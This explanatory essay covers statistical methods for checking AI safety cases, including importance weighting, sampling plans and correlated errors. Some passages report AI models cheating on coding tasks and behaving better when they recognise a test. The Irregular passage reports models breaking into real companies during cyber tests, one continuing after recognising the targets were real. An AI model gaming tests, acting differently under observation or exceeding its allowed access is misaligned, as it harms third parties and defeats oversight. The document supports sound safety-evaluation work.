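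### Why safety claims are different

For the invented case with 200 subclaims, the IAEA formula would give 52 checks if it took ten false subclaims to defeat the case. If one were enough, as it can be, the formula would give 190, almost the whole list. The result depends almost entirely on *M*/*x*, and a safety case has no obvious value for either *M* or *x*.

Containers can be measured in kilograms and invoices in pounds, but safety claims have no common unit. Nobody can put a number on how much danger it would add if the claim that a monitoring tool flags 95% of suspicious requests were false, or if the claim about a fine-tuning recipe were.

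The combined effect of several false claims is also not the sum of their separate effects. If two safeguards back each other up, a false claim about one may do little harm, while false claims about both may defeat the case. Ten false claims about one safeguard may do no more damage than the first. The IAEA's result about spreading a theft across groups relies on the stolen amounts adding up to *M*, so it has no equivalent here.

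A subtle error in a safety case can matter on its own, whereas small diversions of nuclear material have to be numerous to matter. IAEA inspectors use a quick test on many containers and a precise measurement on fewer. To fool the quick test, a diverter might remove only a fifth of the uranium from each container, but would then have to tamper with 375 containers instead of emptying 75, so 96 precise measurements are enough. In a safety case, a subtle bug in one experiment can be as damaging as having no experiment at all.

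The definition of materiality does carry over to safety cases, because it refers to a decision and not to money. Barrett and colleagues use a similar test without numbers. They accept that every safety case contains simplifications that are not strictly true, and ask whether each is "true enough" for the decision. Suppose a developer claims that the model breaks into the mock network in fewer than 2% of attempts. If the real figure is 2.1%, the claim is false but probably immaterial. If it is 40%, the error is clearly material. A fabricated transcript would also be material, even if it came from a minor test, because it casts doubt on everything else the developer submitted.

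### Measuring the importance of a claim

Reliability engineers have a way of comparing parts of a system without a common unit. Birnbaum importance, named after the statistician Z. W. Birnbaum, measures how much the probability that the whole system works changes per unit change in the probability that one part works. For a safety case, the parts are subclaims and the system is the top claim. If the subclaims are independent, a subclaim's importance is

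*I* = *P*(top claim true, if the subclaim is true) − *P*(top claim true, if the subclaim is false).

In a small example of a safety case, the top claim is that a deployed model will not give criminals usable help with a cyberattack. Subclaim A is that every request passes through the developer's own servers, where its safeguards run. Subclaim B is that the model refuses requests for such help, and subclaim C is that a separate filter blocks any harmful answers. The top claim holds if A is true and at least one of B and C is true, written "A and (B or C)". We assume that the three subclaims are independent and that the probability of being true is 0.99 for A and 0.9 each for B and C.

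The chance that B and C are both false is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so at least one is true with probability 0.99. The top claim is therefore true with probability 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801.

If A is true, the top claim's probability is 0.99, and if A is false, it is zero. A's importance is the difference, 0.99. If B is true, the top claim depends only on A, so its probability is 0.99. If B is false, the top claim depends on both A and C, so its probability is 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891. B's importance is therefore 0.099, and C's is the same. By this measure, A is ten times as important as B or C.

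Importance measures how much harm an error would do, not how likely the error is. Multiplying a subclaim's importance by the probability that it is false gives the amount by which confirming it would raise the top claim's probability. This is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 for A and 0.099 × 0.1 = 0.0099 for B, so confirming either one would raise the top claim's probability from 0.9801 to 0.99.

Ranking claims by importance alone avoids giving the developer credit for the confidence that the check is meant to test. If the ranking also counts that confidence, a checker might conclude that A and B deserve equal effort, even though A's score is low only because the developer is 99% sure of A.

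The calculation still depends partly on the developer's confidence. B's importance is low because the developer considers C 90% reliable. If C were actually 50% reliable, B's importance would be 0.495, five times as high. The figures also assume independence, but B and C may fail together if the developer trained the model's refusals and the filter on the same data.

Birnbaum importance also measures one claim at a time, so B and C each look minor, even though the case fails if both are false. The auditors' rule about the total of small errors applies here too, but the checker has to think through combinations of false claims because there are no amounts to add.

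### Checking the important claims and sampling the rest

Under a mixed plan for a safety case, the checker examines every claim above a chosen level of importance and a simple random sample of the rest. Monetary-unit sampling works the same way with value instead of importance: an auditor examines every large invoice and some of the small ones.

DO-178C, a standard for software in commercial aircraft, already sets requirements similarly, according to how bad a failure would be. Rushby (2017) counts 71 objectives for the most critical software, 33 of which need an independent check. For Level D software, where a failure would have only minor effects, there are 26 objectives, five of which need an independent check. The US nuclear regulator also ranks what it reviews by importance to safety.

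In the invented case, the team of ten can make 100 checks in twenty working days. It first checks the 21 warrants. Suppose it then finds that 30 of the 200 subclaims have no backup, like A, while the other 170 each have one, like B and C. The team checks all 30, which leaves 49 checks for a random sample of the 170.

| | Simple random sample of 79 subclaims | Mixed plan: all 30 important subclaims and 49 of the others |
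|---|---|---|
| Chance of examining a given important subclaim | 39.5% | 100% |
| Chance of examining a given other subclaim | 39.5% | 28.8% |

Both plans take the same time. The mixed plan is certain to examine any false claim among the 30 important ones, but it is somewhat more likely to miss one among the rest. Random sampling of the whole list was the best defence against a dishonest developer when all claims mattered equally, but when some matter more, the mixed plan pushes the developer to hide false claims among the less important ones, where they do less damage.

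If the 49 sampled subclaims are all true, and the checks are perfect, the team can say with 95% confidence that at most eight of the 170 are false. Eight false subclaims could still be a problem. Suppose the 170 subclaims form 85 pairs, and the two subclaims in each pair back each other up. If eight are false, distributed at random among the pairs, there is a 16% chance that at least one pair has two false subclaims. A shared cause of error could make this much more likely.

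With more time, the team could check one subclaim from each pair. If all 85 were true, every pair would hold even if the other subclaims were false. These checks would bring the total to 136, which would take a little over 27 working days.

### What happens if the weights are wrong

An auditor can check an invoice's recorded value by asking the customer or looking at the delivery note. The importance of a subclaim is harder to verify because it comes from the developer's own argument.

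In the small example, B is unimportant because of a warrant that either the model's refusals or the filter alone would be enough. Suppose the warrant is wrong because the filter cannot read encoded text and the model does not recognise harmful requests when a user splits them into harmless-looking pieces. If criminals can use either route, the case needs both B and C. The top claim's probability is then 0.99 × 0.9 × 0.9, about 0.80, and B's importance is 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891, nine times the original figure. A checker who trusted the warrant would have left B among the claims to be sampled, and so might never have examined it.

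A developer could also make a weak claim look less important by adding backups. Adding a third safeguard, D, with a claimed probability of 0.9 lowers B's importance from 0.099 to 0.0099. The claim about D might be true and useful, but the developer might also have added it mainly to keep B out of the group that gets a full check.

Checking every warrant before calculating any weights reduces both problems. The checker can also replace the developer's probabilities with 0.5 for every subclaim. A's importance is then 0.75 and B's is 0.25, so A still ranks higher, but only by a factor of three. This prevents a developer from lowering B's weight by exaggerating its confidence in C. Using 0.5 does not help if the warrant is false, because the calculation still assumes that either B or C is enough. Dangers that the developer never listed get no weight under any of these methods.

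The random sample from the less important claims also tests the weights. When the checker finds a false claim there, they should work out whether the top claim would still be supported without it. If not, the ranking was wrong, and the checker needs to look for other claims that were ranked too low for the same reason.

### The dispute over numbers in safety arguments

Calculating a subclaim's importance requires a probability for each subclaim and a rule for combining them. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016; journal version 2017), Graydon and Holloway reviewed twelve methods for calculating confidence in the conclusion of a safety argument, and doubted that anyone had shown how to do this reliably. Five of the methods used Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how the probability of one statement depends on others. Six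 used theories that give separate numbers to belief and uncertainty, and one used weighted averages.

For each of the twelve methods, Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce the inventors' example, then changed the inputs to see whether the answer remained plausible. They found counterexamples to nine. Two of the other three had no worked example they could replicate, and the third had an example that did not suit the test.

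Some methods let many strong claims hide a weak one. If 19 subclaims have high confidence and one has very low confidence, the average is high even when the conclusion needs all 20 to be true. Results can also depend on how finely the author divides the argument. Averaging two subclaims held with 95% and 50% confidence gives 72.5%. If the author splits the stronger one into ten parts, each at 95%, the average rises to 90.9% with no new evidence.

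Another method calculated how confident to be in a system's safety, based on claims that engineers had found and removed its hazards. When Graydon and Holloway cut confidence in the completeness of the hazard list from 85% to 0.01%, the calculated confidence in safety fell only from 89.5% to 86.4%.

The evidence for the methods was thin. Most papers offered a single example with a plausible result. One team ran an experiment with 31 master's students, but used the same data to set up the method and to test it. Another surveyed 21 safety experts, 13 of whom agreed that its method would lead to more accurate assessments, but the survey didn't test whether it did. Graydon and Holloway concluded that the methods needed further validation before anyone recommended using them to help decide whether to put a critical system into service.

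Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) reply in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* that most of the counterexamples arise because the methods calculate confidence in logically unsound arguments. In their approach, reviewers first look for objections and decide whether each claim follows from the ones below it, and they calculate probabilities only after the argument passes. A subclaim with very low confidence would fail this review, so averaging could not hide it.

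They also multiply confidence in the hazards by confidence that the list is complete. With 90% confidence in the hazards, the result is 76.5% if confidence in the list is 85%, and 0.009% if it is 0.01%. They describe the example of splitting a claim into ten as contrived. Dividing one test campaign into ten smaller ones leaves less evidence in each, so confidence in each should be lower than 95%.

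Bloomfield and Rushby's reply helps least when a checker has examined only a sample of the claims. They acknowledge that their formulas are not very sensitive to one weak subclaim among many, and they rely on reviewers to reject it beforehand. Reviewers cannot do that reliably if the subclaim looks sound on paper and nobody has checked its evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby also answer with arguments and recalculations, while Graydon and Holloway asked for controlled experiments or historical studies.

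If each of the 200 subclaims in the invented case independently had a 99% chance of being true, and the top claim needed them all, multiplying those chances would give the top claim a probability of only 13%. If the subclaims might be correlated, a cautious method is to add up the doubts instead. Two hundred doubts of 1% add up to 200%, which leaves no guaranteed minimum probability for the top claim. Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend both calculations but no longer do so for general use, because the calculations almost always give very low confidence in the top claim.

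There is still an argument for using numbers. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the planning of the Bay of Pigs invasion, when officials interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently. They also cite the Challenger disaster, where managers relied on numerical risk estimates despite engineers' serious concerns about the seals in cold weather.

The mixed plan depends less on accurate numbers than the methods that Graydon and Holloway criticised, because it uses the numbers to decide which claims to check, not whether the system is safe. If a claim's importance was set at 0.099 when it should have been 0.12, the claim would probably stay in the same group. But a false warrant that changes a claim's importance from 0.891 to 0.099 would move it to a different group, so the checker should fully check any claim whose importance is in dispute.

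## How errors with a shared cause change what a sample shows

In the invented case, one faulty fine-tuning recipe can make ten test results wrong at once. Errors like these are correlated, so finding one false claim makes it more likely that the others are false too. This correlation doesn't make a random sample less reliable if the checker only wants to know what share of the claims on the frozen list is false. It does make the result less reliable when the checker examines only a few groups, or uses one safety case to judge the developer's next one.

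### Why a random draw still works

Once the list is frozen, each claim on it is already true or false. A shared cause may have made ten of them false, but it did so before the sample was drawn, so only the checker's selection of claims is left to chance.

To prove this, number the claims from 1 to *N*, and let *x*ᵢ be 1 if claim *i* is false and 0 if it is true. The share of false claims is

*p* = (*x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*_N) / *N*.

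In a simple random sample of *n* claims, every claim has the same chance of being drawn, *n*/*N*. The expected number of false claims in the sample is therefore

(*n*/*N*) × (*x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*_N) = *np*.

Dividing by *n* gives *p*, so on average the share of false claims in the sample equals the share on the list. The proof doesn't depend on where the false claims are on the list or why they are false.

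The confidence limits also remain valid when errors share a cause. The chance of drawing any given number of false claims depends only on the number of claims on the list (*N*), the number sampled (*n*) and the number on the list that are false (*D*). For every possible arrangement of errors, the method wrongly rules out the true value of *D* at most 5% of the time. Its average error rate across all arrangements is therefore also at most 5%, whatever process produced the errors.

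Suppose ten of the 200 subclaims are false and the checker draws 50 at random. The chance of drawing at least one false subclaim is 94.8%, whether the ten are scattered across ten groups or fill a single group.

This guarantee depends on drawing the claims at random, so it doesn't hold if someone selects them by judgement. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute consider asking an AI agent to pick out a few key papers from a large body of safety research. They point out that this makes the evidence easier to combine but requires people to trust the agent's judgement about which papers matter. The calculation also assumes that the checks are perfect, so it doesn't account for flaws the checker cannot see.

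### Checking a few groups thoroughly

A checker has practical reasons to work through whole groups of related claims. The first of ten claims about a fine-tuning recipe might take two expert-days, because the checker has to learn how the recipe works, while the other nine might take half a day each. The checker may also have permission to see confidential records for only one branch of the case.

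The table compares three plans for using 50 checks when ten of the 200 subclaims are false. In the second and third plans, the checker chooses the groups at random.

| Plan | Chance of finding an error if the ten are in ten different groups | Chance if the ten fill one group |
|---|---|---|
| 50 claims drawn at random from the whole list | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| Five claims from each of ten groups | 95.7% | 50% |
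| All ten claims in each of five groups | 98.4% | 25% |

A checker examines five of the 20 groups, chosen at random. If all ten false claims are in one group, the checker has a 25% chance of finding all ten and a 75% chance of finding none. If they are spread over ten groups, the checker finds none only when all five chosen groups come from the other ten, which happens 1.6% of the time. In both cases, the checker finds 2.5 false claims on average.

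The time saved by checking whole groups does not make up for this. At the times per check given above, 50 random checks would touch about 19 groups and take 53.5 expert-days. In the same time, reviewers could check eight whole groups, or 80 claims, but they would still have only a 40% chance of finding the bad group.

Survey statisticians measure the effect with the intraclass correlation, *r*, which describes how much more alike errors are within a group than across groups. Suppose the checker examines *m* claims in each of several randomly chosen groups, *n* in total, and scores each claim 1 if false and 0 if true. Let σ² be the variance of a single score. Assume that two scores from the same group have correlation *r* and that scores from different groups are uncorrelated.

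The variance of a group's total is the sum of *m* variances and *m*(*m* − 1) covariances, each equal to *r*σ²:

*m*σ² + *m*(*m* − 1)*r*σ² = *m*σ²[1 + (*m* − 1)*r*].

There are *n*/*m* groups. Adding up their variances and dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the estimated error rate:

(σ²/*n*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)*r*].

If the results were independent, the variance would be σ²/*n*. The factor in brackets is called the design effect. Dividing *n* by it gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent checks that would be equally informative. The formula omits a small correction for drawing groups without replacement from a short list.

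If the errors fill one group, the claims in each group are either all wrong or all correct, so *r* is 1. The design effect for checking whole groups is then 10, and the 50 checks give only as much information as five independent ones. When there is one error in each of ten groups, *r* is about −0.05, because the errors are spread more evenly than they would be by chance. The design effect is then about 0.5, which is why checking whole groups does slightly better than the random draw in that column of the table. With a more typical value such as *r* = 0.2, checking five whole groups is worth about 18 independent checks, and checking five claims from each of ten groups is worth about 28.

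A checker who finds several errors can estimate *r* from how they cluster, but a clean sample gives no such estimate, so the checker has to allow for the worst case. If the checker examines five whole groups and finds no errors, then at 95% confidence up to eight of the 20 groups could still contain errors. If every claim in those eight groups were false, there would be 80 false claims. If the checker instead draws 50 claims at random from the whole list and finds no errors, the limit is ten false claims.

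### Judging the developer from one case

A regulator may care less about the 200 subclaims in this safety case than about whether it can trust the developer's next one. Random sampling does not remove the effect of correlation on that question, because all the sampled claims come from a single case, and nobody chose that case at random from all those the developer might write. If the staff who wrote it were unusually careful, or had just adopted a faulty tool, every claim in it reflects that.

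For this question, the whole case acts as one group, so *m* equals *n* and the effective sample size is

*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*].

In this formula, *r* is the correlation between errors in the same case, measured against the developer's average over many cases. If *r* is 0.05, 60 checks are worth 60/3.95, or about 15 independent checks. A checker who checked all 200 subclaims would know exactly how many in this case are false, but as evidence about the developer's process, those 200 checks would be worth only about 18 independent ones. As *n* grows, the formula approaches 1/*r*, which is 20 here, so no number of checks in one case can be worth more than 20 independent checks.

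The formula assumes that the errors are exchangeable, meaning that the probability of any pattern of errors depends on how many there are and not on which claims have them, so every pair of claims has the same correlation. This is not true of the invented case, where errors in two results from one recipe are probably more correlated than errors in a test result and a monitoring figure. If the checker draws claims at random, *r* can stand for the average correlation over all pairs. The ceiling of 1/*r* applies only while added claims are as correlated with the existing claims as the existing claims are with each other. Claims that rest on new and unrelated methods lower the average correlation and so raise the ceiling.

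*r* is easier to picture as variation in the error rate between cases. Suppose the developer's error rate averages 5% across cases. Under exchangeability, *r* is the variance of that rate between cases divided by 0.05 × 0.95. An *r* of 0.05 therefore means a standard deviation of about 4.9 percentage points, so an error rate near zero in one case and 10% in another would be quite normal.

The effective sample size of 15 should not be used in the rule of three, because it describes how precisely the checker can estimate an average, and the chance of a clean sample also depends on how the error rate varies. With independent errors at a rate of 5%, a sample of 60 would be clean 4.6% of the time. If the rate varied from case to case along a smooth curve (a beta distribution) with *r* = 0.05, the sample would be clean about 25% of the time. If about half of the developer's cases were perfect and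 the rest had an error rate just under 10%, the average and *r* would be the same, but the sample would be clean 49% of the time. When the rate varies in either of these ways, a clean sample is much weaker evidence that the developer's average error rate is below 5%.

Spreading the checks over several cases yields more information. If the checker draws 20 claims from each of three cases, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, and the 60 checks give about as much information as 31 independent ones. This assumes that the three cases are independent, which is doubtful if the same team wrote them with the same tools.

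The same formula appears in *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, an unreviewed forum post about a method in which AI systems argue over a claim and a judge combines the evidence. In the post's central example, a hidden shared mistake occasionally makes every piece of evidence wrong at once. Suppose a subclaim rests on 11 tests, each wrong 10% of the time, and the developer accepts the majority result. If the tests are independent, the majority result is wrong about 0.03% of the time. If they all fail together, it is wrong 10% of the time, and adding more tests of the same kind does not help. Each test is wrong 10% of the time either way, so examining the tests one at a time cannot show whether they fail together.

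The post suggests estimating the correlation from a developer's past record, but acknowledges that a patient adversary could build up a good record first. Bowkis and colleagues add that the correlation can change suddenly, for example if a new model learns to manipulate its own training. Every earlier study that assumed this could not happen would then become unreliable at the same time, even if it contained no other mistake. An *r* estimated from a developer's last five cases would therefore not be reliable for such a model.

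### When one check can expose a shared flaw

Correlation can also make an error easier to find. Suppose a bug in a scoring program makes all 200 subclaims false. Checking any one of them will expose the problem, provided the check works. The effective sample size is only 1, but one check is enough to settle whether this case is sound.

The benefit depends on how much of the list the flaw affects. Let π be the checker's initial probability that the flaw exists, and let *L* be the chance that all checks come back clean if it does. Assume that without the flaw every claim is true and the checks always come back clean. Bayes' rule then gives

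*P*(flaw, after clean checks) = π*L* / (π*L* + 1 − π).

Suppose π is 10% and the check sensitivity is 0.8, so a check of a false subclaim misses the error 20% of the time. If the flaw makes every subclaim false, *L* is 0.2 after one check and 0.04 after two. If it affects only ten subclaims, or 5% of the list, the first check has a 5% chance of picking a false one, and *L* after that check is 1 − 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.96.

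| Clean checks | Probability of a flaw that makes all 200 claims false | Probability of a flaw that makes ten claims false |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 2.2% | 9.6% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 9.3% |
| 20 | Practically 0 | 4.5% |
| 60 | Practically 0 | 0.7% |

One clean check lowers the probability of the larger flaw to 2.2%. Lowering the probability of the smaller flaw by as much takes about 37 clean checks. With a higher starting probability of 50%, the larger flaw would still have a 17% probability after one clean check, and the smaller flaw would have a 6% probability after 60.

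In the invented case, a faulty fine-tuning recipe is a smaller flaw because it affects only one group of ten. Errors that come from one team's assumption or one unusual data set are likely to be limited in the same way. A flaw that affects everything is more dangerous if it goes unnoticed, but it is also the easiest kind to find with a small sample, as long as the checks can detect it.

The near-zero figures in the table assume that each check has its own independent chance of catching the flaw. If the checker uses the same faulty scoring program, every check will miss the bug, and 60 clean results will be no stronger evidence than one.

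### Shared causes in AI safety cases

Bowkis and colleagues trace correlated uncertainty in safety research to the AI agents that do the work, the people who review it, and the research process itself. Agents may have the same biases because they were trained on the same data or with the same reward model, the system that scores a model's answers during training. Reviewers share human blind spots, and researchers reuse each other's methods and assumptions.

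Their main example is ten papers that each provide evidence that a new model is not scheming, or pursuing a hidden goal. If the papers are independent, they make scheming look very unlikely. But all ten might assume the same theory of how AI models come to behave as they do. If that theory is wrong, the developer has much less evidence than it seems, even if each paper reported its experiment correctly.

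The shared causes of error most likely to affect a safety case include weak elicitation, which means failing to bring out the model's full ability before testing it. If the fine-tuning recipe, the prompts or the software tools given to the model are poor, the model scores too low on every dangerous task. All the errors then make the model look safer than it is.

A shared grader can have a similar effect. Developers often use an AI model to score thousands of test answers because people can't read them all. If the grader treats a polite opening as a refusal and overlooks the harmful instructions after it, the claims about hacking, weapons and fraud may all be wrong. Re-running the tests with the same grader would give almost the same scores.

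Data contamination occurs when test questions or answers end up in a model's training data. It can bias a test for or against the safety case, depending on the claim. A model that has memorised the answers to a hacking test will look more capable than it is, which makes it harder to show that the model can't hack. But if a model has memorised which requests a safety test contains, it may refuse all of them and still comply with new ones, which would make it look safer than it is.

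A more unusual shared cause is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its good behaviour in a hundred tests may be a poor guide to how it behaves with customers, even if different teams wrote the tests and the tests cover different subjects.

Small clues can be enough for a model to recognize a test. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI research agent that stores a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", where the model under test can see the name, which a human researcher would be unlikely to do. They add that models can sometimes detect who wrote a text from subtle features, so a model might recognize a test in ways that no human reviewer would think to check.

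An agent that writes many tests can be a shared cause of error in its own right. If one model writes and runs the experiments behind 50 subclaims, a tendency to cheat could affect all 50. Bowkis and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic showing that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time on impossible coding tasks, though the rate on ordinary research tasks may be much lower. Training on human approval also makes the remaining errors the kind that reviewers are least likely to notice.

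Some shared causes are easy to find by asking which claims use the same grader or recipe, but the claim list doesn't name others. Bowkis and colleagues also warn that three or more pieces of evidence can depend on one another even when no two of them are correlated. The design effect would not account for this dependence because it uses only correlations between pairs.

### Repeating a test or adding a different one

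*The geometry of AI validation* (Fitas, 2026) distinguishes random error, which repeating a test reduces, from structural blindness, the uncertainty that would remain even if the developer ran every existing test an unlimited number of times. Testing under a new kind of condition can reduce structural blindness.

Fitas models an AI system as having some reliability under each condition it might meet. Each test measures a weighted average of those reliabilities, and the system's reliability in real use is another average with different weights. Fitas proves that the tests determine the reliability in real use only if the weights for real use are a combination of the tests' weights. Otherwise, two systems can have identical results on every test and still perform differently in use. The largest possible difference equals the distance between the weights for real use and the closest combination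 of the tests' weights.

Evaluation awareness is a simple example. Suppose a model behaves safely 99% of the time when it thinks it is being tested, and every test measures only that condition. In real use, the model thinks it is being tested 10% of the time, which contributes 0.1 × 0.99, or 9.9 percentage points, to its overall safety rate. In the other 90% of use, it could always or never behave safely, so the overall rate is somewhere between 9.9% and 99.9%. A thousand more tests of the same kind might refine the 99% to 98.7%, but the range would stay about 90 points wide. One good test of how the model behaves when it does not think it is being tested would narrow the range far more.

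Fitas works out a second example exactly, for AI systems that generate many candidate answers, score them and return the highest-scoring one. Suppose a system will choose from 100 candidates, but the developer has tested it only with each number from one to ten. Even if the developer knows its reliability in all ten settings perfectly, Fitas's formula leaves a range of up to about 74 percentage points for its reliability with 100 candidates. Choosing from more candidates puts more weight on answers with extremely high scores, which rarely appear in the smaller tests.

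That formula assumes the candidates are independent. The more general result can cover dependent candidates, but only if the developer knows or can separately estimate how much weight each condition has in real use. Fitas's results give no guarantee when a model adapts its answers in ways nobody has modelled. The paper's tests on real data are retrospective, and Fitas describes them as illustrative.

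A checker can still use the distinction when reading a safety case. Ten subclaims that report the same kind of test on ten sets of questions are repetitions. The assumption that those tests cover the conditions of real use is part of the warrant.

### The Irregular incidents

In the spring of 2026, one mistake by a contractor affected tests at four AI developers. The contractor, Irregular, runs simulated cyberattacks to measure what models can do before their release. Some of its test environments were supposed to be cut off from the internet but were not. Models that were meant to attack fictional companies reached real ones and broke into their systems.

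Anthropic was the first to disclose this, on 30 July, and Meta followed on 5 August. Meta attributed the breach to a misconfiguration by Irregular that gave Meta's model internet access, and Irregular described it as the same issue Anthropic had reported (The Straits Times, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*). OpenAI had disclosed a similar incident the day before (Hamit, 2026, *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test*).

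Google confirmed on 18 September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test in May. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that Google found no damage and did not regard the behaviour as a sign of misalignment. The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test* reports that Google also told AFP the model had stopped on its own in all three cases.

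*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) argues that these incidents, which looked in the news like four developers losing control of four models, should be read mainly as a problem at one supplier. Someone estimating how often test environments fail across the industry should not count them as four independent failures. If each developer had claimed in its own safety case that its cyber tests were isolated, one cause would have made all four claims false.

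Not every incident disclosed that summer had this cause. In a different test, OpenAI's models exploited a previously unknown vulnerability to reach the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI also distinguishes the Irregular incident from one at the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given models internet access.

Published accounts differ on how far the shared cause extended. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the disclosures to a single test scenario, in which the name of a fictional company happened to match a real web address. But Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in three different scenarios, only one of which involved the matching name. The incidents shared an open internet connection. If Irregular's account is right, a checker might need to re-examine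 only the results from one scenario, whereas Anthropic's account would put in doubt any result from an environment with the same fault. Irregular has a commercial reason to prefer the narrower description, although it acknowledges that most of the issues it found were due to internet access controls.

The incidents also provide some evidence that a model's beliefs about its situation can affect many results at once. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, so they initially took the real systems for part of the exercise. One model reasoned that its planned attack would be unacceptable on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation and went ahead. Another stopped once it concluded that its target was real. A third, older model recognised in all four of its runs that the system was real, and continued anyway. Anthropic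 cautions that these were isolated incidents, not a controlled comparison. They still suggest that a model's behaviour in a test can depend on whether it believes the systems involved are real, and that the size of this effect differs between models.

The open connection was a shared fault, and how easily a checker could have found it depended on what they examined. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its models could have obtained internet access and found six in which a model had broken into a real system. A checker who read transcripts at random would have needed about 55,000 for a 95% chance of including at least one of the six. The checker would also have had to recognise the incident. Irregular notes that the incidents usually occurred hundreds of steps into a run, in logs already full of legitimate simulated attacks. A checker could instead have tested the claim that the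 test machines were isolated by trying to open an outside web page from one of the affected machines.

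## When the checker misses what the developer missed

Most checks in a safety case are less conclusive than trying to open a web page from a test machine. A reviewer can spend two expert-days on a fine-tuning experiment and still miss a bug in the training code. Most of the earlier calculations did not account for such misses.

### Adding missed errors to the arithmetic

Suppose the check sensitivity, *s*, is 0.7, so that checking a false claim exposes the error 70% of the time. To expose a particular false claim, the checker has to draw it, which has a probability of *n*/*N*, and then recognise that it is false, which has a probability of *s*. Each false claim therefore escapes with probability 1 − *sn*/*N*. If the checker's misses are independent, the chance that all *D* false claims escape is approximately

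*P*(no error exposed) ≈ (1 − *sn*/*N*)^*D*.

Suppose 10 of 200 claims are false, and a checker examines 50 claims at random, with a 70% chance of recognizing each false claim it examines. The chance that it exposes no errors is about (1 − 0.7 × 0.25)^10, or 14.6%. An exact calculation, which accounts for the checker never drawing the same claim twice, gives 14.2%. The chance of exposing at least one error is therefore about 86%, compared with about 95% for perfect checks.

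The loss is modest because a sample of 50 contains 2.5 false claims on average, and the checker needs to recognise only one. Restoring the 95% chance of finding at least one takes 73 checks instead of 51, which adds 44 expert-days. A clean result also rules out less. After 60 checks that find nothing, the list could plausibly contain up to eight false claims if the checker never misses one, but up to 12 if the checker's sensitivity is 0.7. For *n* checks with sensitivity *s*, the rule of three becomes *p* ≈ 3/(*sn*).

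Imperfect checks matter more when there is only one error to find. Fifty checks would expose a single false claim 17.5% of the time instead of 25%, and even checking all 200 claims would expose it only 70% of the time. Similarly, the checker examines all 21 warrants in the invented case but would still accept a false one 30% of the time. A second reviewer would lower that to 9% if the two reviewers' misses were unrelated.

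### When the checker has the same blind spot

Suppose the developer and the checker both learned the same fine-tuning recipe from a published paper and trust it, but the recipe fails to bring out the model's hacking ability. The checker re-runs the developer's ten tests with that recipe, gets the same low scores and passes all ten subclaims. More time or care would not have helped, because the checker ran each test correctly.

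The table shows how much the result depends on the pattern of the misses when ten of the 200 subclaims are false. Sensitivity is 0.7 in both middle rows.

| What the checker misses | Chance of exposing an error with 50 checks | Chance with all 200 claims checked |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95% | 100% |
| Each false claim 30% of the time, independently | 86% | Over 99.9% |
| All ten false claims together, 30% of the time | 66% | 70% |
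| All ten false claims, every time | 0% | 0% |

Bayes' rule shows what a clean result is worth if the checker cannot see the flaw. As before, π is the checker's initial probability that the flaw exists. Let *c* be the chance of a clean result if it does not. An invisible flaw has no effect on the checks, so the chance of a clean result is also *c* if the flaw does exist. Then

*P*(flaw, after a clean result) = π*c* / (π*c* + (1 − π)*c*) = π.

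If the probability of the flaw was 10% before the review, it is still 10% after 60 clean checks, or after 200.

In practice, checkers do not know whether they share the developer's blind spot. Suppose there is a 30% chance that they do, and that otherwise a large enough sample is certain to expose the flaw. As the sample grows, the chance of a clean result when the flaw exists falls to 30%. If the probability of the flaw was 10% before the check, a clean result can reduce it to 0.03/(0.03 + 0.9), or 3.2%, but no lower.

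### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) reports that the defence company BAE Systems drew up the aircraft's safety case with a team at the Ministry of Defence, and that another company, QinetiQ, acted as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to passages of the review quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

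The Nimrod safety case missed the key dangers. The fire started when fuel leaked onto hot pipes in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression (Haddon-Cave, 2017). Haddon-Cave's review blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The people writing the safety case ended up documenting what everyone already believed. An adviser who shared that belief could have read twice as many pages and still had the same reason to accept them.

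The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), a guide for UK nuclear inspectors, reproduces Haddon-Cave's list of common failings. Safety case writers tend to argue that a system is safe instead of examining what could make it unsafe, and auditors tend to check how a case was produced rather than whether it is right. Writers also neglect the people who operate and maintain the system. Operators at the RAF Kinloss base did not know that the original Nimrod safety case existed. The guide recommends that writers "assume it's unsafe until proven safe".

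The Nimrod safety case had other problems besides a shared assumption. Haddon-Cave called it "riddled with errors", so a competent check of even a small sample would probably have found some of them, whatever the checker believed about the aircraft.

### Why reviewers may miss errors in AI-written research

AI systems now do some of the research that safety cases rely on. Bowkis and colleagues argue that errors in this research will tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. They focus on tasks that have no clear test of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding how much an experiment on a small, deliberately flawed model reveals about a much more capable one.

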